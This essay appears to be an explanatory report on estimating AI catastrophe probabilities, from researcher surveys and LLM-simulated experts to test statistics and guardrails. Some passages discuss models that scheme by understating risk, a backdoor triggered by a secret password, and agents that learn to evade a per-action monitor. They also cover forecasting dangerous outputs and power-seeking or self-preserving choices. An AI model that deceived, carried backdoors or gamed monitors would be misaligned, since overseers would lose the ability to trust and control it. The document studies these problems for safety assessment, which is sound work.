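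Suppose a biologist puts the yearly chance of a deadly man-made epidemic at 0.5% with today's AI and at 2% once a model can solve laboratory problems as well as leading virologists. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can already do so. Her overall estimate is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.65%

If testers then announce that a model has passed, she should immediately raise her estimate to 2%. The estimate triples because she was wrong about when a model would pass, although her opinion about biology hasn't changed. Forecasters have often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so anyone who uses an overall estimate like this should check what capability it assumes and whether a model already has it.

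A conditional forecast needs resolution criteria for its condition as well as its outcome. The biologist might be imagining a model that helps a novice through months of laboratory work, while the testers give the model written questions. If she would not expect the risk to quadruple when a model passes a written test, she should make her 2% conditional on success in a laboratory trial and give a different figure for the written test.

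The early arrival of the capability also doesn't test the 2% estimate. Someone who thinks the skill makes no difference would stay at 0.5%, and each year without an epidemic would be only about 1.5% more likely on his view than on hers. It would take about 200 such years to favour his view by 20 to 1. Better evidence would have to come long before then, from studies of what people can do with the model and from attempts that the authorities detect.

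Meanwhile, governments and funders have to choose between such estimates. Clancy built an economic model to assess whether to speed up scientific research, which would improve health and raise incomes but might also bring engineered pandemics sooner. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, the experts' figures make speeding up science a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is far higher with the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the two groups' near-term forecasts scored about equally in results published the following year, which gives little reason to prefer either.

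## How wording and choice of respondent change the stated probability

In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question about extinction, so the eightfold gap between their medians came from the difference in respondents rather than wording. Other researchers have asked similar people differently worded questions and found some gaps far larger than eightfold.

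### Three versions of one question

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, went to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The invitation offered a $50 reward and was deliberately vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Replies came from 2,778 people, about 15% of those with working email addresses.

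Most respondents received one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and period named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
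| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the event in the second question can't be more likely than the event in the first. Yet the median answer to the second question was twice as high. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance, and the smaller 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

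Adding a deadline of 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by an amount that could easily be due to chance. Either the researchers think nearly all the risk falls within the next century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

Respondents also answered a broader question, in which they assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. This is lower than the figures in the table, even though the question assumes the most powerful technology and its category is at least as broad. People seem to give a catastrophe less probability when they have to take that probability from other outcomes.

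Answers about dates were even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and others for the probability that this would happen within a given number of years. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. The surveys also gave later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task, which may be partly an effect of wording. Grace and colleagues can't explain that gap, but they point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science, and only the question about occupations made them think about particular jobs first.

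### What the 2024 survey added

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It removed replies from people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. On the question about future AI advances that set no deadline, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%.

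Researchers' opinion of the risk probably changed less than the doubling of their median estimate suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. In 2024, 51% did so across all three questions combined.

The choice between mean and median matters because the answers are so spread out. Suppose three researchers say 0.1%, 5% and 50%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 18.4%, and their geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is 2.9%. Choosing which of these to quote as "the researchers' estimate" means choosing how much weight to give the most worried person. More optimistic forecasts also vary widely. Sarma and colleagues report that the expert panel's median was 60% for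 AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%.

With a response rate of 10%, the people who gave a risk of at least 10% make up only about 5% of those invited. Nobody knows what the people who didn't respond would have said. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of nonresponse bias in 2023 and found none large enough to change the results much. The choice of whom to invite may matter more. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys like this may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less than they used to.

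### Percentages and rare events

A follow-up to the persuasion tournament found a much larger effect when researchers varied how they asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. According to Grace and colleagues, the answers were much lower when the question included the odds of some improbable events as examples, and they differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 1% and one in 100 million.

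Both formats influence the answer. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage, because it is the smallest whole number above zero. If the question includes the odds of being struck by lightning, she may conclude that her answer should be close to those odds. The experiment can't show which answer is closer to the truth. It suggests that many of these people had no settled credence in the range below a few percent and based their number on cues in the question.

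This matters for any decision that depends on a small probability. In the earlier example, a developer with $100 million to gain and $5 billion to lose should release its model if the chance of an attack is below about 2%. If an adviser would say 5% in one format and one in ten million in the other, the choice of format would determine whether the developer releases the model. The question and examples the respondent was given are therefore worth checking before using a stated probability of 1% or less.

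An interviewer can also check a low probability by comparing it with chance events that people understand. The chance of flipping ten heads in a row is about one in 1,000, and the chance of twenty in a row is about one in a million. If someone says 1% but also thinks the catastrophe is less likely than ten heads in a row, her answers contradict each other and she can revise them.

AI researchers may be less suggestible than the public. Grace and colleagues mention that researchers have quantitative training and that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so further examples of rare events seem unlikely to lower researchers' answers drastically. The training is the better reason, because people who already think the risk is high have more motivation to spend time on it. The link between thought and concern is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to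 a different question.

### Conditions and other people's answers

Public statements by individual researchers are even harder to compare than survey answers, because each researcher chooses what to estimate. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from that year. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's overall estimate could be lower than Irving's if Williams thinks governments will probably intervene.

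Irving's figure comes from an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the series' makers admit their sample is unrepresentative. They approached people through their own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and safety team members are over-represented.

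Conditional questions cause confusion even in careful surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When asked, without that condition, how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian, the median expert expected roughly no change from today's two. These answers are compatible, because a 25% chance of an outcome need not change the median forecast, but a reader who saw only the first would be more alarmed than one who saw only the second.

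The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the report first gave this figure as the probability of the scenario, and the institute corrected it after criticism. One expert might be certain that the scenario won't happen but expect 23% of her colleagues to think it did. Another might see a 23% chance that it happens so clearly that everybody agrees. Both would answer 23%, although their credences in rapid progress are 0 and 0.23.

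The size of the harm in the question affects the stated probability as much as the conditions do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, using a Delphi study, in which people answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. "Catastrophic" here covered outcomes that humanity would survive, such as a million deaths or financial losses of $100 billion, so these estimates are less pessimistic than they seem when compared with the surveys of AI researchers.

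The experts' answers also don't determine the total risk. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the catastrophes could only happen all together or not at all, the chance would be 10%.

### Who answers, and what they have just heard

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey on the causes of this disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the rest included doctoral students, fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

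Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. For example, 63% of all respondents had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, which doesn't fit this figure.)

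Sceptics might not worry more if they knew the arguments. People who find the arguments unconvincing have little reason to learn the vocabulary, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a programme that selects people interested in the subject. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, whose average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If safety researchers had made up half the sample instead of a tenth, the overall average would have fallen from 3.1 to about 2.5, from mild agreement to disagreement.

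Hearing the arguments changes some people's answers, at least immediately afterwards. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event, which lasted about an hour.

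The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each range, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down.

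The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, which helps explain why they started far above the researchers' median of 5%. Unlike the researchers, they were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of this, and puts the risk at 40% if it happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate would be 10%, but she would answer 40% to the Harvard question.

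The seven answer options may also have pushed answers up. Five of them were above 20%, and the lowest, "under 5%", covered everything from 4% to one in a billion. Someone who assumed the middle option was the moderate one would have chosen 40–60%.

The study, which the speaker helped write, had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just listened for an hour to someone who hoped they would. Still, it is plausible that arguments move newcomers more than experts. Months of debate barely moved the tournament's participants, who had mostly settled their views, while people hearing the arguments for the first time have more to learn from them. The results of a survey of newcomers may therefore depend heavily on which case they heard last.

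### Fifty simulated experts

Risk models may need probabilities from human experts for dozens of steps, and experts are expensive and slow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts as one obstacle to such models. Barrett and colleagues tried using a language model in place of the experts.

One Delphi study used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each a role such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. Each simulated expert stated a probability and then saw a summary of the others' answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final estimate was a weighted average that favoured experts whose answers changed least between rounds, so a stubborn expert could get as much weight as a knowledgeable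 one.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The questions appeared after December 2023 and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model should not have known the answers. The simulated experts gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus crowd and had a better calibration score.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because cautious answers can earn a good calibration score without insight. Barrett and colleagues consider the comparison unfair to the model, because the crowd could use news from months after the model's training ended. Having less information makes it harder to be accurate, but a forecaster can still be just as well calibrated by staying closer to the average. Comparing Brier scores would have shown whether the model could also tell likely events from unlikely ones.

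Barrett and colleagues limit their claim to the questions they selected, and selection can make a well-calibrated forecaster look poorly calibrated. Suppose a crowd gives 5% to each of 1,000 events and 50 of them happen, which is perfect calibration. A researcher then picks 100 of the questions, favoring those with surprising outcomes, and 15 of these events happened. On this set, the crowd looks overconfident, and a model that assigns 15% to every event looks perfectly calibrated. Nothing suggests that Barrett and colleagues chose questions this way, but a set of 100 can differ considerably from the full collection just by chance.

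They then asked the simulated experts about defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a safety case. The estimates ranged from 19% to 73%:

| Defeater | Estimated probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% |

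Barrett and colleagues present it as a strength that each estimate varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten repetitions, but repeating the same method can't reveal an error in it. Success on the Metaculus test questions is also little evidence that these estimates are accurate, because those questions had dates and clear outcomes. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has neither, so nobody will ever be able to determine whether 71% was a good forecast.

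Fifty copies of one model also contain much less information than fifty people. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, then n of them are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty experts are worth about two. With 0.9, which seems more realistic for a single model playing different roles, they are worth 1.1. Human experts read the same papers and share mistakes too, but they at least have different jobs and memories.

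### How accurate are machine forecasters?

Better models could overcome some of these problems. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, review the evidence up to early 2025. Several studies from 2024 claimed that language models forecast nearly as well as superforecasters, but critics found serious mistakes in them. Some studies used too few questions. Others asked about events that the model had already read about in training, or let it search the web for articles published after the outcome.

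ForecastBench avoids these mistakes by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Lee and colleagues give these Brier scores from its first round, in the summer of 2024:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| Median of the public's forecasts | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.133 |
| 50% for every question | 0.250 |

The best model was therefore about as accurate as the combined forecast of ordinary people. Older models had scored above 0.2, and models with more training computation did better. Newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also beat earlier ones in competitions run by Metaculus. AI has advanced a lot since 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. In February 2026, however, the Forecasting Research Institute was still asking its panel when AI would beat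 superforecasters on ForecastBench, which suggests it hadn't yet.

Wording affects models' answers as well as people's, and models often fail the consistency checks described earlier. Lee and colleagues report that the program that won one Metaculus competition improved its forecasts by also asking about the alternatives. For a question about whether the economy would first shrink in the autumn, it also asked about the summer and the winter. Similarly, researchers gave catastrophe a smaller share in the survey that required them to divide 100% among several outcomes.

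Even if a model beat superforecasters on questions that resolve within months, its estimate of the probability of extinction would be as untested as a human forecaster's.

### Asking AI systems about AI risk

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models the 2023 survey's question about future AI advances. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers in 2023 answered between 0% and 70%. When asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control in 88% of their answers.

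The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, including earlier surveys and arguments about them, so this agreement should not be treated as 241 expert opinions. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned experts, researchers, surveys or forecasts. Kauk thinks their answers are plausibly an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training that developers use to shape a model's answers. An assessor who adds the models' answers to the researchers' survey as a second source is probably counting some of the same evidence twice.

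The match with the researchers' latest median, also 10%, doesn't confirm either figure. Half the models came out before March 2026, months before AI Impacts published that result, so they can't have been trained on it. They could still have learned the same mixture of 5% and 10% from the earlier surveys and years of people quoting them.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. If price roughly tracks ability, one could argue that more capable models assess the danger more accurately. Their higher estimates may also reflect more exposure to writing by people worried about AI, or different training in how to discuss the subject. Giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its estimate, but raised the upper end of its plausible range.

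Asking an AI model whether AI systems deceive people raises a further difficulty. The simulated experts gave a 19% chance that models "scheme", which means hiding their real aims to get through training or testing. A scheming model would have a reason to give a low figure, and an honest model might give one because it believed it, so the answer barely helps to tell them apart. For a model as weak as GPT-4o-mini, ignorance is a likelier problem than deceit, but the objection grows stronger as models become more capable, which is also when an evaluator would most want to rely on them.

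Models' estimates can also become circular over time. If newspapers report that AI systems estimate the risk at 10%, and the next models train on those reports, a later survey may get the same answer. In Kauk's study, newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' estimates, though no higher. He suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If such a model still gave 10%, it would at least have produced the figure without copying it, and researchers could investigate what it was based on.

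Language models may be more useful for testing questions than for answering them. Kauk's survey took 3,330 model calls and a single day, so researchers could try hundreds of wordings, deadlines and answer scales before surveying people. If a small change in wording doubled the models' answers, researchers would have good reason to test both versions on people.

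## Probabilities estimated from tests of a model

A developer can run a model many times and count how often it does something harmful, rather than asking a language model how dangerous AI is. If failures are common, the count gives their frequency directly. But safety tests of a finished model may produce no failures, and the developer then has to work out how strongly that result suggests the model is safe.

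### What a clean test proves

Let p be the chance that the model fails in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would give a clean run only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about a hundred, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. A million trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 3 in a million.

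That still allows about 300 failures in 100 million uses. Even a true rate of 1 in 100 million, far below the limit, would leave a 63% chance of at least one failure. To lower the limit to one expected failure, the developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure, or three for every use. Evaluation sets typically contain only hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

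The "95%" means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. An evaluator's credence that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what they believed before the test. A Bayesian who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gets almost the same limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). But that is an odd starting point for a finished AI model, since it implies a 99% chance that the failure rate is above 1%.

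Other prior probabilities give very different answers. Suppose one evaluator thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion, while her colleague gives the higher rate a 1% chance. After a million clean trials, her probability for the higher rate falls from 50% to 27%, and his falls from 1% to 0.37%. Over the next 100 million uses, she expects about 27 failures and he expects about 0.5. In relative terms they disagree slightly more than before the test, because a million trials are too few to distinguish the two rates.

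### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft computers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. They consider this requirement reasonable because, even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

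Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once every 10 billion hours on average, so engineers testing one copy could expect to wait over a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could expect to wait 114 years.

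Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior belief about it should give this chance that it survives another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. The same reasoning applies to trials instead of hours: after a million trials without a failure, there is only about a 1% chance that the next 100 million will also have none.

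Stronger prior beliefs can support a stronger conclusion, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer tests a program for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. She can conclude this only if she believed roughly the same thing before the test.

A developer's record can inform a prior belief about its next product. If its last n products all succeeded, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 92%. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. The assumption is at least as doubtful for an AI model designed to do things the developer's earlier models couldn't.

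Fixing each failure as it appears brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need to see the system run longer without failure before they can trust the fix.

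AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of conversations with a model at once. Butler and Finelli found that testing is feasible for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 days instead of over a million years. But someone still has to judge whether each of a model's answers is a failure, and a popular model's users soon have more conversations with it than any test included.

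### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors rarely have a credence for every possible failure rate, and if they invent the missing ones, they may add assumptions that nobody can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, partly address this problem by asking only for a credence θ that the developer has met an engineering goal, a failure rate of at most ε. Their method then considers every full set of credences consistent with that one and picks the set least favourable to the safety claim.

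After n clean trials, the resulting credence that the failure rate is no higher than p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

for any p above ε. The formula assumes that if the developer missed its goal, the true rate is only just above p, since a system like that is the hardest bad one to catch. The table applies the formula to an AI model with a goal of one failure in a billion uses that has passed a million clean trials.

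| Credence before testing that the model meets its goal | Limit supported with 95% credence after testing | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 in a million | 514 |
| 50% | 2.9 in a million | 295 |
| 90% | 0.75 in a million | 75 |

The ordinary limit of 3 in a million is therefore about right for an assessor who starts out undecided. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a company wants to show that its self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The ordinary method requires 275 million miles without a death. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if she was 10% confident.

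Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple backup systems, which engineers can verify separately, might justify the 90%. It is harder to justify that much confidence in a language model before anyone has tested it. No number of clean trials can support a limit below ε, because the assessor did not specify how likely such low rates are.

The method also shows how much earlier evidence still counts after an update. Suppose the first version of a car has driven its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that a new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if she is 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than 69 million because her 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the first version. AI developers update their models often, so even a small doubt about whether an update made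 a model worse could mean losing much of their earlier evidence.

Assumptions that are cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider the claim that a program has about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 requests without failing. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs to see 4,602 requests without a failure to support the claim. In one of their cases, a second assessor gives three broad ranges of failure rates the same probabilities as the first does, but assumes nothing about how probability is spread within each range. She needs 46,861. Salako and Muhammad accept that claims of extremely low failure rates will still depend heavily on prior beliefs.

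### Forecasting failures that testing didn't produce

Counting only failures loses information, because a model may refuse two dangerous requests despite having a 1 in 100 chance of answering one and a 1 in a billion chance of answering the other. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a model answers a request the request's elicitation probability. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so testers can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

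Larger sets of requests tend to contain worse ones, so the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of requests. Jones and colleagues found that when this probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks toward zero by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third each time, from −6 to −4 and then to about −2.7 and −1.8.

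| Number of requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Extrapolated |

The full method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, fits a straight line to these points, and extends the line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, explains why the highest values in many distributions should follow such a line.

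To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence.

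However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer who sees a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of these.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

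They also tested whether different instructions from a business customer could lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In cases where no instructions had yet made the model favour the bad action, which developers most need to forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

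Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets, and they drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source. They think forecasting for billions of requests would need only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from a thousand requests to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and a small error in a line fitted to ten points grows as the line is extended.

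### Estimating rare outputs from inside a model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate much smaller probabilities in much smaller models: how often random text would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They first ran each model about 4 billion times and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

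One approach, called importance sampling, changes the inputs to make the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If an input appears 10,000 times as often as it naturally would, a failure on that input counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

The other approach uses the model's internal activity. Wu and Hilton recorded the numbers inside the model just before it chose a token, and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined the first part of each record with the second part of every other, making about 4 billion artificial records from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these that would have produced the target token. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

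The Brier score barely distinguishes between such small probabilities, so Wu and Hilton used a proper scoring rule that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4, whether the true probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Importance sampling did best by this measure. Recombining internal records did worse, but better than ordinary sampling.

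Wu and Hilton remain interested in a model's internal activity because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. If a model misbehaves only after seeing a secret password, a search may never find the password. They give the example of a model that scrambles its input with a standard cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but one can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the scrambled outputs as random.

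Their experiments covered only single tokens and artificial text, whereas a dangerous plan would take many tokens and perhaps many actions. Several papers from 2026 continue this work:

- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps the single-token problem but divides a rare event into stages. An event with a probability of 1 in 100 million might consist of four stages that each have a 1 in 100 chance given the one before, and testers can estimate each of those with a few thousand samples.
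- *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) retrains a model to make a failure more common and uses importance sampling to estimate the original rate for a fixed input. The training does not need any examples of the failure.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid retraining. They look at partly written answers and spend more samples on those whose internal signals suggest that a failure is coming. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling gives, including for modern large models.

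These methods reduce the number of samples that testers need, but the answer is still a failure rate for the inputs they chose.

### Bounding the risk of each action

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes checking each action just before an AI system takes it. A separate program would calculate an upper limit on the probability that the action breaks a safety rule in its context, and block the action if the limit was too high. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes this research, which Bengio did in 2024 with Michael Cohen and others.

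The program can't know which explanation of the world is correct, so it considers many and updates its credence in each as data arrive. It then looks for one that is both plausible and cautious, meaning that it predicts a high chance of harm. In a simplified example, an AI agent wants to delete some files:

| Explanation | Credence | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The files are temporary copies | 90% | 0.01% |
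| Another program still uses the files | 9% | 5% |
| A hospital depends on the files | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is about 1.4%, so a program that blocked anything with an average above 2% would allow the deletion. A program that instead used the worst explanation with a credence of at least 5% would get an upper bound of 5% on the chance of harm and block the deletion. Lowering the minimum credence to 1% would raise that bound to 90%. A program this cautious might block almost everything, and Bengio lists excessive caution among the unsolved problems.

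The mathematical results assume that the program's initial credences do not rule out the true explanation. Bengio and his colleagues proved one version for data that arrive independently from an unchanging source and another for the more realistic case in which they don't. Their simulations agreed with the theory, but only in toy settings where exact Bayesian calculations are possible.

A working version would need a neural network to approximate these calculations, and someone would have to translate safety rules from ordinary language into events with probabilities. The network would make mistakes, and the AI agent might learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates. Bengio thinks the approach is still promising because more computing power would improve the approximation, so safety could increase along with capability.

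Even a perfect limit on each action's chance of causing harm would not make deployment as a whole safe. If every action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, 100 million actions could still cause 100 harms. The developer would have to set the limit based on the expected number of actions.

### Why a test frequency isn't yet a forecast

A failure rate measured in a test applies to that test's mixture of requests, which may differ from the mixture a guardrail receives after release. For example, if 99% of test requests are ordinary and never cause a failure, and 1% are attacks that succeed once in 10,000 attempts, the overall failure rate is 1 in a million. If attacks make up 10% of requests after release, the rate rises to 10 in a million, although the model hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software can be much more reliable for one user than for another,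 and that engineers had no way to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another.

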